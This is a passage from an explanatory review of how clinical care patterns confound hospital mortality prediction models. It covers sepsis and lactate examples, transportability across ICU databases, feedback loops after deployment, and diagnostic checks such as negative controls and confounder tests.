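The observed gap of 9.6 points therefore rules out biological invariance unless the flag is wrong at least 6.3% of the time. The error rate could be that low only if sepsis were always fatal. When the unflagged patients are also included, only an error rate of exactly 10% reproduces all four death rates.

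The error rate is 10% if biological invariance holds, but the data can't establish that it does, because the different-care explanation fits them with no errors. Checking the flag against experts' diagnoses for a sample of patients would provide the missing evidence. An error rate clearly different from 10% would count against biological invariance, at least within this simple model. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers instead of one flag, and nobody has yet worked out a general version of the calculation for them.

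### Tests that would settle the question

If staff at both hospitals gave every patient a perfect sepsis test, analysts would know whether 30% or 34% of hospital A's patients had sepsis, and they could compare death rates among patients who truly had it. Shahin and colleagues prove that this works for any test that captures everything about a patient's physiology that matters for the outcome, provided every hospital uses the same assay and admits the full range of patients.

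No such test exists for sepsis, and few tests of any kind are given to every patient. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 American hospitals. Lactate was missing for 29.2% of them in the first day and bilirubin, a common liver test, for 9.1%. Some blood counts and kidney tests are nearly universal, but none measures everything that affects a patient's chance of dying.

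Two imperfect tests could also be enough. If staff do both on everyone, each hospital supplies three independent figures, since the four combinations of positive and negative results must add up to 100%. Two hospitals supply six figures, which is just enough to find six unknowns. Two of these are the shares of patients with sepsis at each hospital, and the other four are how often each test is wrong for patients with sepsis and for patients without it. The difference between the hospitals' patients helps resolve the ambiguity it caused earlier.

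Analysts can then find the death rates. Suppose they learn that 30% of hospital A's 1,000 patients have sepsis and that one of the tests is wrong 10% of the time. If 230 patients test positive and die, and 150 test negative and die, the death rates *d*₁ with sepsis and *d*₀ without it must satisfy:

$$270\,d_1 + 70\,d_0 = 230, \qquad 30\,d_1 + 630\,d_0 = 150$$

The solution is 80% and 20%. Getting the same answer at hospital B would support biological invariance, and a different answer would refute it.

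Veterinary researchers use the first part of this method to evaluate tests for animal diseases that have no perfect test. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three requirements: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must make their errors independently. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, could not assume independence for two antibody tests because both measured the same biological process. Lactate and blood acidity would have a similar problem in hospital patients, because a build-up of lactate usually comes with more acidic blood. The proof also simplifies physiology considerably by treating it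 as having only two states, such as sepsis or no sepsis.

### When a result leads to treatment

Exclusion is the most doubtful assumption, because staff order tests to act on the results. The American sepsis rule that Rhee and colleagues studied requires at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram for patients with suspected sepsis whose lactate is 4.0 or more. Suppose two such patients each weigh 70 kilograms and have normal blood pressure and a lactate of 4.2. If a doctor measures lactate in only one of them, that patient should get at least 2.1 litres of fluid because of the result. If the fluid affects survival, ordering the test affects the outcome even though the patients started in the same condition.

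Trials confirm that test results change treatment. Sundin, Almeida and colleagues (2014), in *Early lactate-guided therapy in cardiac surgery patients*, randomly assigned patients to treatment aimed at lowering their lactate or to care by a team that could not see lactate results after admission. The lactate-guided group received more fluids and more dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, and stayed longer in intensive care (3.5 days versus 2.4). Complication rates did not differ significantly.

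In at least one case, the effect may have led to deaths. *A lactate-targeted resuscitation strategy may be associated with higher mortality in patients* analysed a septic shock trial that compared treatment guided by lactate with treatment guided by capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to the skin after it is pressed). Among 184 patients whose refill time was normal after two hours, those in the lactate group received more treatment, and 40% of them died, compared with 23% in the other group. The researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, and treatment during the first two hours could have affected who was in it, so the result suggests possible harm but doesn't establish it.

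Early deaths also violate exclusion. A patient who dies before a nurse can draw blood has no test, so the absence of a test predicts death for a reason unrelated to the doctor's judgement. Shahin and colleagues avoid this by setting a landmark at the end of the period when staff could have done the test.

They acknowledge that treatment triggered by a result is a more serious limitation. Dropping the exclusion assumption still leaves the comparison between hospitals unresolved, because it allows more explanations and rules out neither of the two in the example. But it can undermine the two-test solution, which assumes that test results are unrelated to survival among patients with the same sepsis status. If a false positive leads to unnecessary fluids that harm the patient, the result affects survival directly and the equations give the wrong death rates.

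### Varying the tests on purpose

Hospitals can get information that ordinary records lack by changing who is tested, or who sees the result, for reasons unrelated to the patient. The most direct way to learn about the 600 patients without a lactate result would be to test a random sample of them. Survey researchers similarly follow up a random sample of people who did not respond, a method Mohan and Pearl mention. If 8 of 100 sampled patients had high lactate, about 48 of the 600 probably did. The sample would also show how strongly lactate predicted death among patients doctors had seen no reason to test.

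Lee, Noaman and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Determinants, and Clinical Associations of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin in Patients Attending*, came close to measuring troponin, a marker of heart damage, regardless of whether doctors saw a reason to. They tested 918 consecutive emergency patients whom doctors did not suspect of having a heart attack or a related condition. However, they included only patients from whom a clinician had already taken blood, which left out people who seemed too well to need a blood test.

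Trials that hide test results from clinicians can separate what a result indicates about a patient from the effects of doctors acting on it. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* describes a trial that introduced a more sensitive troponin test at ten Scottish hospitals. For the first six to twelve months, laboratories ran the new test alongside the old one but concealed its results from doctors. The researchers randomly chose five hospitals to start using the new test first. *Clinical use of lactate monitoring in critically ill patients* describes a similar Dutch trial of 348 patients, which withheld some patients' lactate results from their doctors for eight hours.

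Policy changes are less reliable substitutes. At the hospitals Rhee and colleagues studied, the share of patients with suspected sepsis who had a lactate test rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017, and the national sepsis rule took effect in between. But testing was already becoming more common before the rule, which also covered antibiotics, fluids and blood cultures. Deaths did not change, so the study found no sign that the extra testing saved lives, but it can't separate the effect of testing from the effects of the rule's other requirements.

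Even perfectly random testing would reveal only the untested patients' lactate, and two hospitals could still differ in both their patients and their care. To tell those differences apart, analysts would need a test that captures the relevant physiology or some other outside evidence.

### Prediction and bounds

A model doesn't have to separate illness from care to predict well. In the two-hospital example, a forecast of 67.6% for flagged patients at hospital A is right under either explanation, as long as the patients and the care there stay the same.

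Differences between hospitals can also make forecasts more robust without revealing their cause. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, penalizes a model if its average error differs between the databases it learns from:

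$$\sum_e \Big[\sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,n_e\,\bar{r}_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

Here *r* is the prediction error for each observation, and *r̄* is the average error over the *n* observations from database *e*. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and higher values make the model rely less on relationships that hold in some places but not others, such as the link between blood pressure drugs and death. The method improved predictions most for the databases that differed most from the training data. Londschien and colleagues state that, because of its weaker assumptions, the method can no longer identify causes.

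Records can also set limits on a quantity when they can't determine its exact value. In the lactate example, 400 of the 1,000 patients were tested, and 200 had a high result. If none of the 600 untested patients had high lactate, the overall share would be 20%, and if all of them did, it would be 80%. A doctor might reasonably assume that untested patients are no more likely to have high lactate than tested ones, which lowers the upper limit to 50%. The range is still wide, but it depends on a stated assumption that readers can dispute.

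## What happens when measurement or treatment habits change?

A prediction that depends on patterns of care is reliable only while those patterns stay the same, and hospitals often change how they test and treat patients. For example, lactate testing became much more common at the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues studied, so by the end of the study period a lactate order was probably weaker evidence that a doctor was worried. A model can also be moved to a hospital with different habits, or its use can change the habits of the hospital where it runs.

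### From one hospital to 204

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested which kinds of information survive a move. The models predicted death in hospital for patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours, using three main sets of inputs. Each set included everything in the one before:

- Latest values (42 inputs) were mostly the most recent reading of each measurement.
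- Trajectories (326 inputs) added how abnormal the readings had been, how much they varied and whether they were rising or falling.
- Observation patterns (510 inputs) added how often and when staff took the readings.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in the eICU database. The main measure was log loss, where lower is better. Predicting the average risk of death, 12.3%, for every eICU patient would give a log loss of about 0.373. The model that used only the latest values scored 0.309.

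Adding trajectories lowered log loss by 0.0136 in Boston and by 0.0145 in eICU, and the eICU improvement appeared in all 30 repeats with resampled training patients. Knowing that a patient's creatinine is rising therefore seems as useful elsewhere as in Boston. But trajectories still depend on care, because treatment alters them and a trend exists only where staff repeated the test. Stable performance also doesn't prove shared biology, as the two-hospital example showed.

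The results for observation patterns depended on where the model had learned them:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss from adding observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Later Boston patients | −0.0056 |
| Boston | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Earlier Boston patients | −0.0054 |
| eICU | Later Boston patients | −0.0038 |

The 95% interval for the second row runs from −0.0009 to +0.0036, so patterns learned in Boston may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or made no difference. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, regardless of size, the Boston patterns made predictions worse by 0.0034. They helped at 48% of the hospitals, about the rate expected by chance.

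Patterns learned from many hospitals transferred to Boston, and the number of patients doesn't explain why. The benefit remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients. Expanding the Boston training set to 29,444 patients by adding the later Boston patients still produced no clear benefit in eICU.

Pike suggests that the variety of hospitals matters more than the number of patients. A model trained on one hospital can learn what a blood test at four in the morning means there, whereas a model trained on 200 gains most from patterns that hold at many of them, such as staff checking patients more often as they get worse. This is plausible, but the two databases also differ in their patients and record-keeping, and Pike acknowledges that the study can't separate these influences. A cleaner test would keep the total number of patients the same and draw them from one, ten or a hundred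 hospitals in one database.

Pike cites two other 2026 studies with similar findings. Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues, in *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*, found that observation patterns made models of death from sepsis less transportable. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *From predictive signal to deployable value*, found that such patterns added little to trajectories when predicting acute kidney injury in intensive care. The first study's objection is that observation patterns can do harm in a new hospital, while the second's is that they may not be worth including at all. Yamamoto and colleagues, like Pike, used MIMIC-IV and eICU, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

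Kidney injury models often lose accuracy in new hospitals. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), a review, lists a model with an AUROC of 0.911 where it was developed and between 0.760 and 0.865 at four other sites, where it also overestimated risk. Differences between the hospitals' patients could cause such a drop even if every hospital measured creatinine on the same schedule.

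### Fewer readings, or the same number at other times

Pike deleted readings from eICU records and recalculated all the inputs, so the measurements changed but the patients did not. The table shows how observation patterns affected log loss at hospitals outside the training set. The first column of results is for models trained on complete records. Recalibration keeps the model but rescales its predictions to match the death rates in records with similar gaps. Retraining builds a new model from records with similar gaps.

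| Readings left in the test records | No adjustment | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.0040 | | |
| Half | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| All but the last 12 hours | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | |

With half of the readings gone, observation patterns no longer clearly helped, and with three-quarters gone they did harm. A likely reason is that the model treated a sparse record as a sign that staff were not worried. Retraining restored the whole benefit, while recalibration restored only part of it. Retraining's success shows that the remaining readings still contained useful patterns and that the problem was the mismatch between training and use.

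Retraining made predictions worse on complete records. In Pike's tests, log loss on these records was 0.0035 higher for the model retrained on half of the readings and 0.0175 higher for the one retrained on a quarter. The second increase is larger than the entire gain from trajectories. A hospital would therefore need to know how complete its records will be before choosing a model.

Another option is to combine two models' predictions. Pike used data from 10,909 eICU patients to weight two Boston models, one that used observation patterns and one that didn't. The weight on the model with observation patterns fell from 0.498 for complete records to 0.257 when half of the readings remained and 0.091 when a quarter remained.

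The timing of the readings also mattered. In one experiment, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's readings, either chosen at random or spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.043 for the Boston model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the model with trajectories. Deleting the last 12 hours of readings raised log loss by 0.032 for the first model and 0.007 for the second, compared with deleting the same number of readings at random.

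The 0.043 may reflect the random deletion as much as the model. If patients have hourly readings and each reading has a one in four chance of being kept, nearly three in ten patients will have a gap of at least 12 hours somewhere in the two days. Real intensive care records seldom have such gaps, so the model was tested on patterns that were rare in its training data. Spread-out readings look more like ordinary charting on a less intensive schedule.

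Real changes in testing are not random either, as Pike acknowledges. A hospital that cut back on routine blood tests would probably still test the patients it was worried about. Each remaining test order would be a stronger sign of danger than before, so a model trained on data from the earlier period might underestimate those patients' risk.

### When doctors learn which tests matter

A model can itself change who gets tested, which Groenwold calls the curse of knowing. Suppose a family doctor measures cholesterol only in patients who seem at risk of heart disease. A model trained on her records will associate a missing cholesterol result with the lowest risk. If the doctor then learns that cholesterol is an important predictor in the model, she may start measuring it in everyone, and whether a patient was tested will no longer indicate risk.

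Groenwold's simulation gives each of 20,000 invented patients two characteristics between 0 and 1. One is a test result, *x*, which is in the record only if the doctor orders the test. The other, *u*, is never in the record but affects both the patient's risk and the decision to test:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,5-3x-5u}}, \qquad P(\text{no test}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3+2x+2u+4xu}}$$

Among patients whose test result is or would be 0.5, one with a *u* of 0.9 has a 73% risk of the outcome and a 17% chance of going untested, while one with a *u* of 0.1 has a 5% risk and an 83% chance of going untested. A test order therefore gives the model information about *u* that it can't get from the result.

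Groenwold fitted a model with a missingness indicator to these patients, about half of whom had the test, and applied it to 20,000 new ones under four testing policies:

| Who gets the test after deployment | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
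| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

While testing habits stayed the same, the model did better than one built and tested on complete data, which had an AUROC of 0.663. When everyone had the test, the model lost this advantage and overestimated risk by about ten percentage points, because it had learned that doctors test the patients they worry about. That error doesn't affect the AUROC, since adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

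The random policy is the most worrying case for anyone monitoring a model. The AUROC drops from 0.699 to 0.541 because the reason for testing has changed. Checking the share of missing values would not reveal the problem, since about half of the patients have a result, as in the training data.

Filling in missing test results with statistical estimates instead of using an indicator gave an AUROC of 0.622 under the old testing habits and 0.663 when a random half of patients had the test. The second figure is suspiciously good because it equals the result with no missing data. The estimates probably used the outcome, as they did when Groenwold built the model, but a doctor making a prediction would not know it yet. Groenwold doesn't recommend either method for every situation and advises developers to consider how doctors will order tests once the model is in use.

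How the hospital presents the model also matters. Groenwold expects less change if the model runs inside the record system and only flags patients, because doctors may not know its inputs, whereas a paper score chart lists them. The simulation can't show how often doctors change their testing in practice. CONCERN's interim analysis, the one relevant result from a working system, is reassuring because it found no need to update the model.

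### A successful warning spoils the next model's data

A model that prompts effective treatment changes the relationship between its inputs and the outcome. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous pattern in their blood results. Without a warning, 40 of the 100 would die, along with 45 of the other 900. The hospital installs a model that warns doctors about anyone with a risk above 20%, and early treatment cuts the deaths among the 100 patients to 10. It then retrains the model after every 1,000 patients, using only the newest records:

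| Version | Risk it has learned for the pattern | Warning? | Deaths among the 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| Second | 10% | No | 40 |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 10 |

The second version makes the same mistake as the asthma rule, except that here the first version's warnings led to the treatment that made the pattern look safe.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem with real records in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used 130,000 critical care admissions from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023). The models predicted death and acute kidney injury. In the three scenarios, the hospital retrained a model after using it,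 built a new model while an older one was already affecting care, or used two models at once. All three can make predictions worse. In a figure caption reproduced by Newswise, the team attributes the problem to "mixed associations", because the records now include at-risk patients who avoided the bad outcome.

Two models can interfere with each other even if they predict different things. Suppose that 20% of patients with rising creatinine used to die, and that a kidney model now prompts treatment that reduces this to 12%. A model trained on earlier records to predict death will now overestimate these patients' risk. A model trained on the latest records will learn the 12% rate, and will underestimate the risk if the hospital later switches the kidney model off. Vaid describes this problem in an article on Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* page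 and recommends that hospitals track which patients' care the predictions affected.

With such a list, analysts could give affected patients less weight when retraining, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for predictions that further treatment is pointless. But in the example, doctors treated all 100 patients with the dangerous pattern because of the warning. Excluding them would leave no patients with that pattern, so analysts still couldn't learn the risk without treatment.

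A hold-out set avoids this by leaving some patients' care unaffected by the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, points out that this raises an ethical problem. If the hospital withheld the warning for 10 of the 100 patients, it would get a rough estimate of their untreated risk, but about three more of those 10 would die than with the warning.

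### Predictions that make themselves true

The opposite feedback occurs when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) returned to the example of fast-growing tumours that respond well to radiotherapy. They showed that the usual tests can make a harmful policy look successful.

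Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 1,000 patients with advanced cancer, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. To spare patients the side effects, it starts treating only those with the better predicted survival. This removes treatment from everyone with a fast-growing tumour:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
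| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Another 100 patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' chances of survival now differ more. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' own numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually large.

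The warning about blood results has the reverse problem. A yes-or-no flag for the dangerous pattern has an AUROC of 0.70 before the hospital acts on it. With early treatment, 30 fewer patients die and the AUROC falls to 0.54. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might switch it off.

The researchers prove, for a simple setting, when each of these happens. The model divides patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only one of the groups. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC will stay the same or rise, however accurate the model was at first. If they reserve it for patients at high risk, the AUROC will fall. Since care changes for only one group, three facts are enough to tell whether the policy did harm: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether the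 hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the AUROC rose or fell.

Calibration has a similar problem. If a model's forecasts match the death rates both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, then in this setting its use has not changed anyone's outcome. In the blood-results example, if the model forecast that 40% of the flagged patients would die, and 40% still died after the warnings began, the warnings prevented no deaths. This doesn't apply to forecasts used only for other purposes, such as planning beds.

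Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and models have more than two groups, so the three-fact test has limited practical use. The researchers recommend it only for examining a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper evaluation. Still, the examples show that a high or rising AUROC can't establish that a model is safe to use for treatment decisions.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, a retrained model gives similar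 patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the new records contain no transplant patients who had it, so retraining can't correct the prediction. Retraining does correct the blood-results model in its third version, but only after the error has led to 30 deaths.

A prediction can also prevent doctors from learning, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. Suppose doctors take two patients off ventilators because of a poor prognosis, and both die. One would have died anyway, and the other would have recovered. Their records may look the same, and both predictions count as correct.

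### Evidence from hospitals that use these models

Nearly all of this work uses simulations, invented cases or proofs. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, evidence that intensive care prediction models improve outcomes is scarce, and studies of working systems have rarely tried to measure feedback.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC after deployment, such as the one a University of Michigan team reported for the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, may sometimes mean that a model has helped patients and made the remaining cases harder to predict. They give no evidence that this happened in Michigan, and a later analysis there by Kamran and colleagues makes it unlikely. If warnings had been prompting doctors to treat sepsis, high scores should have come before the first orders for antibiotics, fluids or tests. The analysis found that scores before those orders predicted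 sepsis no better than chance.

The updated Epic model is harder to judge. The rate of sepsis did not change after the model was introduced, so there is no sign that it prevented cases or created them through extra testing. But any feedback from the older model's warnings would have been present both before and after the introduction.

Researchers also need to know what doctors did with the predictions to interpret a change in accuracy. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes care without a model from four ways of using one, which depend on whether doctors follow its recommendations strictly or modify them, and whether the hospital can carry out all of the resulting decisions or only some. For example, a model that recommends intensive care will have little effect if the unit has no free beds. Some hospitals record that they have installed a model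 but not which patients' doctors used it, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors nearly always act on a warning and the predicted event then seldom happens, the model's apparent errors may be correct warnings that led doctors to prevent the event. But the warnings could also have been false alarms, and the treated patients' records can't rule this out.

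Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues favour cluster-randomized trials like CONCERN's. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a hospital's patients and care may change before the results arrive. But if the model also ran in the comparison units, with its predictions hidden from staff, researchers could compare its accuracy in the two groups. If the groups had similar patients and shared few staff, the difference in accuracy would measure how much the model's use had changed its own performance.

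## How can confounding by care be detected in a model?

Developers can look for signs of confounding by care before they run a trial. They can train a second model on care data alone, evaluate only the predictions made before clinicians appear to have recognized the condition, or delete readings from the test records. Other checks range from short scripts to interviews with doctors about why they treated one patient and not another.

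### Scoring patients within groups

The cheapest check is to group patients by how often staff tested them and calculate the AUROC within each group. It needs only the model's scores, the outcomes and a count of tests. Suppose a hospital has these 10,000 patients:

| | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily tested | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 800 |
| Lightly tested | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 8,910 |

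A model that knows only the group gives everyone in the first row a risk of 20% and everyone in the second a risk of 1%. In 63% of the possible pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died was heavily tested and the survivor was not, so the model ranks them correctly. In 3% it is the other way round. In the remaining 34%, both patients come from the same group and have the same score, which counts as half right:

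$$0.633 + 0.5 \times 0.342 = 0.80$$

Within either group, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Its overall AUROC looks respectable, but a doctor can't use the model to identify which of the heavily tested patients are in danger.

Even a model trained without care data can show the same drop. Suppose a model uses only blood pressure, and that 20% of the 1,000 patients with low pressure die, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. Its overall AUROC is also 0.80. If doctors order many tests for exactly the patients with low pressure, the AUROC within each group is again 0.5. If they order many tests for 800 of those patients and 200 of the others, and risk depends only on blood pressure, the AUROC is 0.61 among the heavily tested and 0.65 among the lightly tested. The AUROC drops because grouping patients by testing also groups them by severity, and patients who are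 about equally ill are hard to rank by risk.

The drop is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the drop in a simpler model, such as one based on routine vital signs. If both models drop by about the same amount, differences in severity may explain most of it. If the full model drops much more, it probably depends on testing. The comparison is imperfect because treatment also affects vital signs.

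When grouping patients by number of tests, analysts should count only the tests done before the prediction. A high AUROC in every group suggests that the model doesn't depend mainly on the number of tests, but it could still rely on which drugs patients got or the hour of their blood tests. Small groups also give noisy results. With 90 deaths among 9,000 patients, chance could move an AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.06 in either direction, and splitting those patients into five equal groups would raise this to about 0.13 in each group.

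### Comparing patients with the same outcome

Another approach is to test whether a model's scores are related to care among patients who had the same outcome. A simple correlation between scores and test counts proves little, because patients who die tend to have more tests and any useful model gives them higher scores. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposed a partial confounder test that takes this into account. If *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* the model's score and *c* the suspected confounder, the test starts from the hypothesis that the score and the confounder are unrelated once the outcome is known:

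$$P(\hat{y}, c \mid y) = P(\hat{y} \mid y)\,P(c \mid y)$$

The test first estimates how the confounder varies with the outcome. It then shuffles the confounder among patients many times, favouring swaps that preserve this relationship. For test counts and death, this is roughly like shuffling the counts separately among patients who died and among those who survived. The shuffled counts are still higher in patients who died but are otherwise unrelated to the scores. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the counts are at least as strongly associated with the scores as the real counts are. A small value is evidence against the hypothesis.

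The test works on a finished model without retraining it. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variation in the scores at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confounder had to account for about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

Spisak tried the test on models that predict autism from brain scans of 866 people. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variation in who had autism but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the test detected clear bias. It still detected some bias after one standard correction (*p* = 0.009) but no longer detected any after another. Both corrections raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. Correcting for head movement instead lowered it to about 0.70. The original model may have gained some of its accuracy from head movement, or the correction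 may have removed real information about autism, which Spisak warns can happen when a correction is unnecessary.

A companion test, the full confounder test, checks whether the confounder could explain all of a model's success. In this test a small *p*-value is a good result, as *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains in applying both tests to UK Biobank data. The model that uses only the testing group would not get a small *p*-value, because its scores never vary within a group.

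In hospital records, death is a crude measure of severity, because survivors range from people with a broken wrist to people who nearly died. This matters less for imaging centres. In the second blood pressure example, 80% of the survivors with low pressure were heavily tested, compared with 2% of the other survivors, so the partial test would report bias in a model that uses only blood pressure. For measurement intensity, a positive result means that the model's scores follow testing more closely than the outcome explains, and severity alone can cause this. An analyst could also compare patients with similar severity scores, but those scores are imperfect and some include treatment.

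A negative result applies only to the confounder tested, and that confounder must be in the record. The test also makes assumptions about how the confounder varies with the outcome, and it gave too many false alarms in simulations with extremely skewed data. Counts of medical tests are often skewed, so analysts may need to transform them first, as Spisak did with head movement data.

### Effects that should not exist

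When a model or study estimates a treatment's effect, analysts can check whether it also finds an effect where none is possible. A negative control is an outcome the treatment cannot affect, or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. Analysts repeat the study with the control in place of the real outcome or treatment. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people who had a flu vaccine went into hospital less often during the flu season. The difference was virtually the same before the season began, when there was little flu to prevent, which suggests the vaccinated people were already healthier.

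Outcomes measured before a treatment are convenient negative controls in hospital data. Norepinephrine that a patient started at noon can't have changed her lactate at eight that morning. If an analysis shows such an effect, the treated patients were probably sicker in ways the analysis hasn't adjusted for.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a control used to detect confounding: the treatment must not affect it, and it must share the confounders that worry the researchers. For drugs, the paper suggests checking that the label does not list the control outcome as a side effect and that trials, case reports and animal studies give no sign of a link. The FlatASCEND comparison of statins and blood glucose was in effect a negative control, but it probably failed the first condition, since statins may raise glucose slightly.

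The second condition is harder to check. Suppose doctors give a useless drug to 1,000 patients, half of whom are frail, and not to another 1,000, of whom a fifth are frail. Frailty is not in the record. It raises the risk of death from 10% to 40%, and the risk of the control outcome from 2% to 4%:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 250 | 160 |
| Control outcomes | 30 | 24 |

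The drug appears to cause 90 deaths. The control outcome has the same confounder, but its difference of six cases could easily be due to chance, so the check would probably miss the bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main result, and that two biases can cancel each other out.

A positive result can also mislead, because biases other than confounding can produce it. Patients on norepinephrine have more blood tests, so staff are more likely to discover an unrelated condition such as an underactive thyroid. If an analyst used underactive thyroid as the control outcome, the drug would seem to cause it even if treated and untreated patients were equally likely to have it.

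Using many control drugs makes the check depend less on any one of them. Penning de Vries and Groenwold cite two example studies that used 37 and 67. If drugs with no effect appear harmful on average, analysts can compare the main result with the distribution of the control drugs' estimated effects instead of with zero. This assumes that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the control results.

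One method goes further and uses a control outcome to estimate the treatment's effect. Suppose *Z* is lactate on arrival, *A* is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and *Y* is a score for organ failure the next day. The analyst fits

$$E[Z \mid A, Y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 Y$$

and estimates the effect as −β₁/β₂. If arrival lactate is 0.5 higher for each extra point of organ failure, and 1 higher in treated patients than in untreated patients with the same score, the estimated effect is −2. The treated patients arrived in worse condition but ended up with the same organ failure, so the treatment must have lowered their scores by about two points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that the estimate becomes biased if the treatment helps some patients more than others. It also requires that the score a patient would have had without treatment accounts for the whole link between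 arrival lactate and treatment.

Analysts can also invent a treatment that has no effect and check whether their method wrongly finds an effect. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) call this a global null analysis in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*. It can expose errors in the method but not unrecorded confounding of the real treatment, because analysts can use only recorded data to assign the invented treatment. Tjandra and colleagues stress that no analysis of the records can verify that they include every confounder.

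### A cancer model that flags another cancer

A related check is whether a model's score for one disease also predicts others. If it does, the model may be detecting general poor health or frequent contact with doctors. *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records* (Reincke and Aghaeepour, 2025) reports such a test of a model that predicts pancreatic cancer from the sequence of diagnosis codes in a patient's history. In a new group of 2.3 million patients, the model predicted pancreatic cancer, but its scores were also correlated with ovarian cancer.

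The model was probably the one in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, which learned from the records of 6 million Danish patients. Its AUROC for cancer within three years was 0.88, but fell to 0.83 when the researchers left the last three months before diagnosis out of the training data. Those months probably contain many codes from doctors investigating the first symptoms. The Danish model's AUROC was 0.71 on the records of American veterans, and retraining raised it to 0.78.

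An AUROC for one disease barely measures whether a model confuses that disease with another. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 patients develop pancreatic cancer and another 100 develop ovarian cancer. A model flags the 1,000 patients in the worst general health, including 80 with each cancer. Its AUROC is about 0.90 for either cancer. If it stopped flagging the 80 patients with ovarian cancer, its AUROC for pancreatic cancer would rise by only 0.0004, because they are a tiny part of the comparison group. Training on pancreatic cancer alone therefore does little to make a model distinguish the two cancers.

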